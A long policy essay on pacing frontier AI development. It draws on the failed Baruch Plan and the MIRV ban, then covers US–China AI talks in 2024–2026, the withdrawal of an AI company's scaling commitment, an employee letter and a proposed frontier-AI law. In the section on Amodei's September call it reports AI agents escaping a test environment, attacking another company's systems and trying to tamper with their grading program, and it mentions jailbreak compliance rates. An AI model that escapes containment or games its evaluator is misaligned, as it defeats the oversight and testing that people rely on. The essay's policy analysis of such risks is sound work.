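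On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was not final, because the Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the commission admitted in May 1948 that its talks had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

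By the logic of Fearon's war model, the United States had a motive to attack before then. Some people did call for it, among them General Curtis LeMay, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington at least to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why it never happened:

- The public was tired of war.
- The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later.
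- Its planners did not know where the important Soviet targets were.
- An attack would probably have led the Soviet army to occupy much of Europe.

War would have destroyed so much that even a bad peace was better. American officials also underestimated how fast power was shifting, which made both a strike and a treaty seem less urgent.

### Could they have agreed in 1946?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin would not accept foreign inspectors, and a system open enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Most American supporters of international control wanted it only if the United States had to give up little. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer policymaking would have rescued the talks. They list other changes that might have, including Stalin's death in 1945 and a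 more accommodating successor, or equal military power on both sides.

Soviet sources mostly support this view. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's files, which show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Molotov, the foreign minister, had suggested it because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for lacking any controls, but the bomb programme went on regardless. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up the bomb and knew that Truman would not either. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev had privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

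Other writers put more of the blame on Washington. Wu faults the Americans for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks Baruch may have designed the plan as propaganda. The Department of Energy, whose account is not sympathetic to Moscow, concedes that American officials never considered concessions on the core of their proposal. So neither government received a generous offer from the other.

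There is strong evidence, from both before and after the United States presented the Baruch Plan in June 1946, that Stalin would have refused a treaty abolishing the bomb. Such a treaty was probably out of reach by then, and describing the plan as a narrowly missed chance relies on hindsight. If Stalin would have refused every version, Washington lost little by insisting on its own terms. Its clearer mistake was to expect the American monopoly on the bomb to last until the mid-1950s.

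Approaching the Soviet Union earlier might have had better odds, though nobody can show that it would have worked. In 1944, when neither side had a bomb to give up, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the bomb project and start talks on controlling it.

Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that a frightening new technology can turn radical ideas into official policy, but that support for those ideas may not last. They add that negotiators can make compromise harder for themselves, as Baruch did by putting so much emphasis on abolishing the veto. Acheson thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the real sanction would be the threat of war, which no vote in the Security Council could prevent.

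Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against relying heavily on a single case, especially one that differs from AI in several ways. States controlled atomic technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. Additional nuclear weapons also add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after any attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. Without one, power could keep shifting long after a deal, which would make the commitment problem worse.

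### Multiple warheads: the ban that failed in 1970

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to separate targets. American planners wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence. But a missile with ten warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so both sides gain more by firing first. Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another sudden shift in power, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first.

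The United States began flight-testing MIRVs on 16 August 1968. It and the Soviet Union were about to announce talks on strategic arms, but on the night of 20 August Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Johnson called off the announcement. The talks that produced SALT I did not open until November 1969. By then the United States had been testing MIRVs for 15 months, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested a true MIRV.

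Both governments proposed a ban in the spring of 1970:

- **The American proposal** would have banned testing and deployment, with inspectors on the ground to check. The Soviets would have had to stop before their first test, while the Americans kept what they had learned from theirs.
- **The Soviet proposal** would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, with no inspectors. The Soviets could have caught up in the technology while American MIRVs stayed out of service. Satellites could not see inside factories, so Washington had no good way to check a ban on production.

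As in 1946, each side's proposal would have taken away the other's advantage first. The US Senate voted 72 to 6 in April 1970 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons, but the first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, entered service that June. The SALT I agreements of 1972 did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

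The American lead was short. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s. Its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. It eventually had 308 of the heaviest type, the SS-18, with up to ten warheads each. Those missiles alone carried enough warheads to aim almost three at each of the 1,054 American silos for land-based missiles. American officials worried about this threat for much of the late 1970s.

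Henry Kissinger directed the American side of SALT I as Nixon's national security adviser. In December 1974, he told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

Washington and Moscow eventually agreed to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles in the START II treaty of January 1993, when Russia was weak and short of money. Russian critics objected that the ban covered land-based missiles, where Russia was strong, but not submarine missiles, on which the United States relied more. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996. The Russian parliament did not approve it until 2000, and then only on condition that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences remained in force. The United States left that treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

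### Was a MIRV ban available?

Raymond Garthoff, a historian who had served on the American delegation, treats the failure to limit MIRVs as a lost opportunity in *Détente and Confrontation* (1985). Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, is also critical in *Doubletalk* (1980), particularly of the demand for on-site inspectors, which Moscow was bound to refuse. The demand may have been unnecessary, because each side could watch the other's missile tests from a distance and no military would put much trust in a MIRV system it had never flown. A ban on flight tests would therefore have been much easier to check than anything proposed in 1946.

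Kissinger was less apologetic in *White House Years* (1979) than in 1974, and argued that the Soviets had shown no real interest in a ban and only wanted time to catch up. The historian John Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), describes a Nixon administration that used the talks to protect areas of American technological advantage. If that is right, Washington was rejecting a MIRV ban, and its 1970 proposal was mostly for show. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) points to a further obstacle: many parts of the American government supported the programme, each for its own reasons.

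The commitment problem also affected the leader's promises in this case. The United States could have agreed not to deploy MIRVs, but it would have kept what it had learned from testing them. If it had later left the treaty, it could have deployed MIRVs much sooner than a Soviet Union that had never tested any. Soviet negotiators therefore had good reason to refuse a test ban on those terms, and each further American test strengthened that reason.

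The best time for a ban was therefore before August 1968, or very soon after, when the Americans had learned little that the Soviets did not know. By the spring of 1970 a ban was unlikely, and by 1972 American MIRVs were already in service. The missed chance may have been smaller than it looks, because the Soviet position in 1970 suggests that the Soviets wanted to develop the technology before limiting it. But the Americans never offered a test ban without inspectors on the ground, so we don't know how the Soviets would have responded to one.

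Waiting was harder to justify with MIRVs than with the atomic bomb in 1946. A test ban needed far less trust than abolishing the bomb, and the Americans could expect the Soviets to develop MIRVs within a few years and put them on larger missiles. Kissinger's later regret is some evidence that the Americans gave that prospect too little weight.

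## US–China talks on frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

American officials believe the United States leads China in frontier AI, as it once led the Soviet Union in atomic bombs and then in MIRVs. They can try to trade that lead for an agreement now, or try to extend it first. Talks with China between May 2024 and November 2026 produced a promised channel for reporting AI incidents, a recurring dialogue, and an unwritten understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, but no limits on how either country develops AI.

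### From Geneva to Washington

The first official dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The meeting achieved little. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

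President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the two governments planned a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes the board as a place to bargain over things like farm goods and energy, with AI, advanced chips and export controls left "outside the room". The visit produced no agreement on AI itself, but *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety.

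Those talks began in New York in September. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, citing a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led them as part of the regular trade negotiations. The same two officials were therefore responsible for both AI safety and tariffs.

Xi then came to Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold another dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement gave no starting date for the channel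 and, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

Two days later a foreign journalist suggested to China's Foreign Ministry that Beijing had given way. The journalist said that China had long wanted a broad approach that included ethical rules and human control, while Washington wanted a narrow warning system, and that the new arrangement looked more like the American idea. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China would also keep talking to the United States.

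### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. Its new rules also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips they rent in data centres abroad.

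Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the understanding of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but there are reasons not to make much of it:

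- The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out.
- China's own account mentions keeping AI under human control, but no limits on military systems.
- Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A commander might approve a whole campaign once or every strike separately, and both would count as human involvement.

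Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulated for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. But in Shenzhen the same week, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may have meant that he would accept rules written by the two governments but not rules from an international body. Neither government has published any such rules.

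The two governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. No further AI agreement had become public by early December. Progress was slow even on less contentious matters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the governments had promised in September to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, but their armed forces were still working on it in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

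No announced agenda or result included a cap on training compute, a mutual pause or inspections of data centres. Compute came up only as something China wanted to buy. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### How long is the American lead?

| Who | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | About six months for a Chinese company to catch up, if the United States paused alone |
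| Emberson, whom Finke cites | About seven months |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | "At least several months" |
| Trump, September 2026 | At least a year, and two years according to "some people" |

Trump did not explain how he got his figure. Part of the difference may be real, since a comparison of released models misses any that companies have not released. But he was explaining why he would not share, so he had an obvious reason to choose a high number, and the lower estimates agree fairly well with one another.

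The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei will produce chips with 4% as much total computing power as those of the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that tighter export controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

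If the compute behind the best models grew fourfold each year (an assumption made only for this example), a country with an eleventh of the compute would be roughly ln 11 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years behind, or about 21 months. China's actual lag seems to be a third of that. Today's compute gap may be smaller than elevenfold. Chinese companies also have talented researchers, and they get around the controls by renting chips abroad, buying smuggled ones, and training their models on the output of American models (distillation).

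The Institute for Progress forecast that, by the end of 2027, renting abroad would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced compute and smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the United States closed both routes completely, China would lose about 40% of its expected compute. At fourfold annual growth, that would set China back four to five months and extend a US lead of seven months to just under a year. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants is therefore conceivable, but it would probably take near-perfect enforcement of the chip rules and some success against distillation.

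### The American case for waiting

Trump told reporters in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. Bessent had given a different reason earlier that month: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

If China offered to pause and let others verify it, Bessent's objection would no longer hold, but Trump's might. Trump said that the Chinese "want to stop our progress", so he could take such an offer as proof that America should keep going. These statements suggest that Bessent is deferring a limit, while Trump is close to rejecting one for as long as America leads. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, notes a gloomier reading of Bessent's remark, in which Chinese cooperation would not change American policy at all. In November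 Bessent himself argued that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

In May 2026, Anthropic published *2028*, the fullest argument for extending the US lead. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has blocked smuggling, offshore rental and distillation, and its models are one to two years ahead. In the other, it has blocked none of these, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

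The company expects the larger lead to help with safety in two ways. First, it would give American developers time. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent checks, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Second, the lead would give Washington leverage to draw Beijing into cooperation on AI governance.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers have a poor safety record. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that used a common jailbreaking technique, a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

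The argument about time is persuasive up to a point, because a developer with a year's lead can spend three months on testing without falling behind. The argument about leverage is much less complete. Anthropic does not explain what Washington should offer Beijing, or how large the lead must be before it does so. In Anthropic's favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, so an American president could give the same reason for waiting then as Trump gave in 2026.

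### What Beijing wants and why it might wait

The clearest statement of Chinese terms came around the beginning of September, in a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television, quoted by the Center for American Progress. The post set out two principles for the talks. The governments should first distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition. Washington should also show that any rules bind its own companies, for instance through investigations and third-party audits, before it asks China to restrict its models.

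The think tank considers the second demand largely met. Several American states are investigating OpenAI because its models broke into another company's systems, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The first demand is harder because Washington defends the export controls as security policy, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

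Chinese officials have also mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. The wording goes further than anything Washington has proposed. The suggestion may be sincere, but it is also easy for China to make, because a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader more.

China publicly presents AI safety as a matter for the whole world. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, China's Foreign Ministry objected to closed "small circles", according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Xi has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization and said at its opening that AI must always remain under human control. He repeated this to Trump in Shenzhen, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).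 A national standards committee had already listed future AI escaping human control among the risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the May summit had moved AI into a more practical framework for talks and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

The Center for American Progress suspects that the Chinese Communist Party is confident it can control Chinese developers, and worries more that an American company will rush out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. If so, China would gain from an agreement that slowed American companies, even if it had to accept the same limits.

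China also has reason to wait. It has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington allows it to buy, and Bessent says this is because it is trying to build its own. If it succeeds, the export controls will lose much of their force and Beijing will no longer have to make concessions to get them eased. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", and the Huawei figures support this. Executives at Chinese AI companies have said they fear falling further behind for lack of compute.

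China reacted patiently to the November chip rules. Its Commerce Ministry said the rules violated the understandings between the two presidents, but on 24 November it extended a suspension of its own export curbs on minerals such as gallium. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said in The Straits Times, "We do have many options." Xi also wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. This is evidence of patience in a trade dispute, but it is harder to tell whether Beijing would be as patient over limits on AI, since Washington has never offered it any.

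### Chips for safety

Under the most obvious bargain, which policy analysts call "chips for safety", the United States would relax its chip controls and China would promise stricter safety measures. Singer, who supports talks, says Washington should reject this bargain in 2026 as it did in 2024.

The main difficulty with trading chips for safety promises is that China could break its promises and still use the chips for years. A large delivery would also narrow the American lead and leave Washington with less to offer or withhold if Beijing broke its word. In Powell's model, a large enough concession of this kind can stop the bargaining. Safety promises are also hard to check.

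Another objection is that Chinese developers might test whether their models could help terrorists make weapons even without a deal, since China has its own reasons to prevent this. Washington would then be trading chips for a promise of tests that the developers would have run anyway.

That objection works for testing, but not for a cap on training compute. Under a cap, China would have to stop short of catching up, and Beijing would expect something substantial in exchange for that sacrifice. Critics who rule out chips need to say what else Washington could offer. It could offer tariff cuts, though the two governments are already trading those for other things, or promise to slow American development as well, which Trump has refused to do.

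Rented computing power would be a safer concession than chips, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks an agreement. The November rules restrict this access. That may be sensible if the aim is to extend the US lead, but it also gives up one of the few concessions that Washington could later have withdrawn. The low Chinese demand for H200s suggests that offering older chips, at least, would no longer win much from China in negotiations.

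### The case for talking now

Singer wants the two governments to begin with the narrow subject of how to test models for extreme risks. Chinese models will probably soon match the hacking abilities of the American models of spring 2026, and people can misuse a model anywhere, regardless of where it was developed. An American lead of seven months only delays the danger from Chinese models by about that long. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, and users can then strip out the safeguards.

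Singer thinks such a conversation was impossible in 2024 but has since become possible, because Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has designed its own evaluations for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. Singer would still withhold some information, including specialised biological knowledge and the methods testers use to make a model reveal sensitive data.

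Each side might also learn about the other through talks. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Better information could bring the two sides' forecasts closer together and so make terms easier to agree on. But Beijing could be reluctant to talk if it wants to keep its weaknesses hidden.

The Center for American Progress went further than Singer. It wanted the September dialogue to address the pace of AI development directly, and it proposed five outcomes, which are a useful measure of how far the talks got.

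| Proposed result | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems | Both governments promised a channel in September but gave no starting date |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI | No public definition |
| A working group on the pace of development, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no public mandate to discuss pace |
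| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | No public declaration |
| A statement by both presidents on the danger of losing control of AI | No joint statement, though Xi raised human control in Shenzhen |

The two governments came closest to agreeing on a hotline, the least demanding proposal, which requires neither side to give up anything it is building. The proposal to publish research on controlling AI has not succeeded, but it is still of interest because it does not depend much on whether the other side reciprocates, so Washington could pursue it alone. If only American companies published their methods, Chinese developers might still use them, and everyone would be somewhat safer.

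Anthropic and the Trump administration both favour talking to China while trying to extend the US lead. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in early December that the United States insists on a favourable balance of power in Asia but is open to "a deal of some kind", according to The Korea Times.

Combining chip restrictions with talks has so far worked better than one might expect. Washington announced new restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still met Trump. But nothing they agreed on required either country to give up any capability. Chinese negotiators would find it harder to accept a limit on training compute from a government that was further restricting their supply of chips, because they would have to wonder whether the limit was another way to keep China behind.

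### Would a longer lead bring a deal closer?

An invented example helps distinguish better terms from better chances. Suppose, as before, that an agreement is worth 20 in total and that the two countries evenly split the gain over having no deal.

| | Close race | Long American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of no deal to the United States | 5 | 12 |
| Value of no deal to China | 5 | 2 |
| Total gain from a deal | 10 | 6 |
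| What the United States gets from a deal | 10 | 15 |
| What China gets from a deal | 10 | 5 |

Anthropic is right about leverage here, since the longer lead raises the American share from 10 to 15. But the total gain from a deal falls from 10 to 6, which follows from the company's own view that a close race is the dangerous kind. If a long lead lets the United States be careful without China's help, it partly replaces an agreement, and Washington has less to gain from signing one.

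Suppose the race is close today and Washington expects to have the long lead in a year. An even split today would give it 10. Waiting subtracts 1, so it could expect 12 − 1 = 11 even if no deal ever followed. It would therefore turn down the even split however likely it thought a later agreement was. An American official might sincerely describe this as waiting for a better deal, even though Washington would be better off waiting without one.

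China could still secure an agreement today by offering more. If there is a 20% chance that no deal will be possible next year, waiting is worth 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 12 − 1 = 13.4 to the United States. If China shares the American forecast, waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 3.4 to China. Both would be better off signing today, with 15 for the United States and 5 for China, than waiting for the lead to appear.

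But if China expects the race to stay close, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 8 to China. The two sides then need a total of at least 21.4 to agree, so their conflicting forecasts again prevent a deal worth 20. Trump's talk of a lead of up to two years and Beijing's investment in its own chips suggest that the real governments are in a similar position.

A longer US lead could increase the gain from a deal if it hurt China more than it helped the United States. If having no deal were worth −5 to China instead of 2, the total gain from a deal would be 13, more than in the close race. Some Chinese observers reacted with alarm to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 and that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. One Chinese security analyst compared it to a "fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people who were still sharpening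 swords. Such fear might persuade Beijing to negotiate. It might equally persuade Beijing to steal the technology, attack the data centres or spend still more on catching up, as Stalin did when he answered the American bomb with a crash programme.

Events from 2024 to 2026 only weakly support the idea that an American lead in AI brings agreement. China accepted a warning channel closer to the American proposal than to its own, possibly because of American leverage. But Singer's explanation, that Chinese researchers had come to take the risks more seriously, also fits the facts. Leverage would matter most in negotiating limits on development, but Trump cited the American lead as his reason to refuse them.

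Washington could make the argument for a longer lead more convincing by announcing in advance how large a lead it would need before accepting limits, and what terms it would then offer. Beijing would have some reason to doubt the promise, since a stronger United States could always ask for more. But without such a promise, Chinese leaders cannot tell whether the United States is waiting to negotiate or simply intends to win.

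## AI companies that would slow down only together

The heads of the leading AI companies say they cannot slow down because their rivals would not, which is roughly what Bessent says about China. Several add that they would like to slow down. AI companies have promised since 2018 to hold back under stated conditions, but the conditions have been vague, and one company has withdrawn a firmer promise.

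### What slowing alone would cost

A company that stops training new models can keep selling its old ones, so it would lose revenue gradually, as rivals release better models and customers leave. Many of its costs would stay the same. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part comes to about $41 billion a year, or about $20 billion during a six-month pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have both filed to sell shares to the public, and investors would probably not welcome a pause.

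A company that slows down alone might also lose staff, since researchers who want to work on the strongest models can join one that is still building them. But racing also drives people away. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees resigned around the start of September with warnings about safety. One of them, Jacob Coxon, said the companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. Fear of losing staff is therefore a weaker reason to keep racing than fear of losing revenue.

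What rivals do matters most, because a slowdown by one company adds little safety if another builds the same dangerous model a few months later. In a hypothetical example, a company has three rivals, and a slowdown makes the world safer only if all four companies take part.

| | All three rivals slow | At least one rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **The company slows** | 2 | −4 |
| **The company continues** | 1 | 0 |

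This company sincerely prefers a joint slowdown, since it values that outcome at 2 and the alternative at 1. But it will slow down only if it is at least 80% sure that all three rivals will too. If the rivals decide independently, it has to be about 93% sure of each one, compared with 80% if it had only one rival.

If continuing while the others slow were worth 3 instead of 1, because the company could take their customers, it would continue no matter what the others did, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Only enforcement could make it slow down. Both kinds of company can say "we would slow if the others did", and outsiders cannot easily tell which kind means it.

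### Earlier promises

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an early promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI would judge the rival's values and chances itself. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in September 2026, when *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race.

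In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered his own AI company, xAI, that month.

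Later that year, Anthropic went further and committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The company had also hoped that its policy would encourage governments to regulate, but they had done less than it expected. According to TIME, it still promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

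Karpf questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares. He concludes that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is valid but incomplete, because the company knew about them when it promised to stop. Such a promise is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic withdrew this one as those reasons grew stronger. Other companies have less reason to rely on its next promise.

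Companies do slow down alone for short periods. OpenAI paused part of its training after a serious incident in July 2026, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. In November Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. He presents such steps as experiments, with no permanent commitment to repeat them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

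### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work that improves AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

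The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a rough early count that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's company was absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said only that the world might need to slow down "at some point in the future".

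The text asked for tools and left the decision about a slowdown for later, so people who disagreed about whether one was already necessary could sign it. The tools would also take time to build, so anyone who expected to need them had to start early. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Another OpenAI signer, Jason Wolfe, wrote that many experts thought runaway AI progress plausible within two years.

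Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He objected to its language about realising AI's potential and to vague phrases such as "emerging risks", which can mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth accepting to get the signatures.

The letter is still a form of deferral, because its signers named no event that would trigger a slowdown and nobody who would decide. But it is better than simply waiting, because working inspection methods would make a later agreement more valuable and more likely to be possible when the time came. In the example above, they would also help each company trust that its rivals had really slowed. Somebody would have to build the tools first, and the signers addressed their request to a government whose president opposed a slowdown.

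That government could already delay individual companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop companies from training new ones.

### Amodei's call in September

The July incident made the request more urgent. About 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight writes that the agents also tried to tamper with the program grading them.

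On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, swarms of AI agents might be able to take over large parts of the internet, and argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for the others.
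- Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, with help from their governments.
- The United States would seek coordination with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a ladder of four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and wants companies to check one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded, saying "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers will not buy dangerous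 products, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

This was much more support than the companies had given the 2023 letter. But each company can keep the most specific promise, to admit evaluators, without slowing down.

### The November plan

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with an outline for a law. He wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. The law would apply only to frontier companies and would have five parts:

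- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they started to train it or use it internally, and again before release. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that any law could specify a report that a determined company could not game.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed testers would look for biological and cyber dangers and for signs that a model could escape control. Regulators could block risky training, internal use or release.
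- **Evaluators inside the companies.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors. Mowshowitz reports that the companies which had already promised this were not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they wanted to protect trade secrets.
- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
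- **Capability thresholds.** An agency could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of ability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on training compute, but has not proposed any thresholds.

Suppose a company needs 180 days to build its next model with help from its current one. A new model would make the work 2 or 10 times faster, but the company may not use it until the waiting period ends. The table shows the total days until the next model is ready.

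| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| 10 times | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

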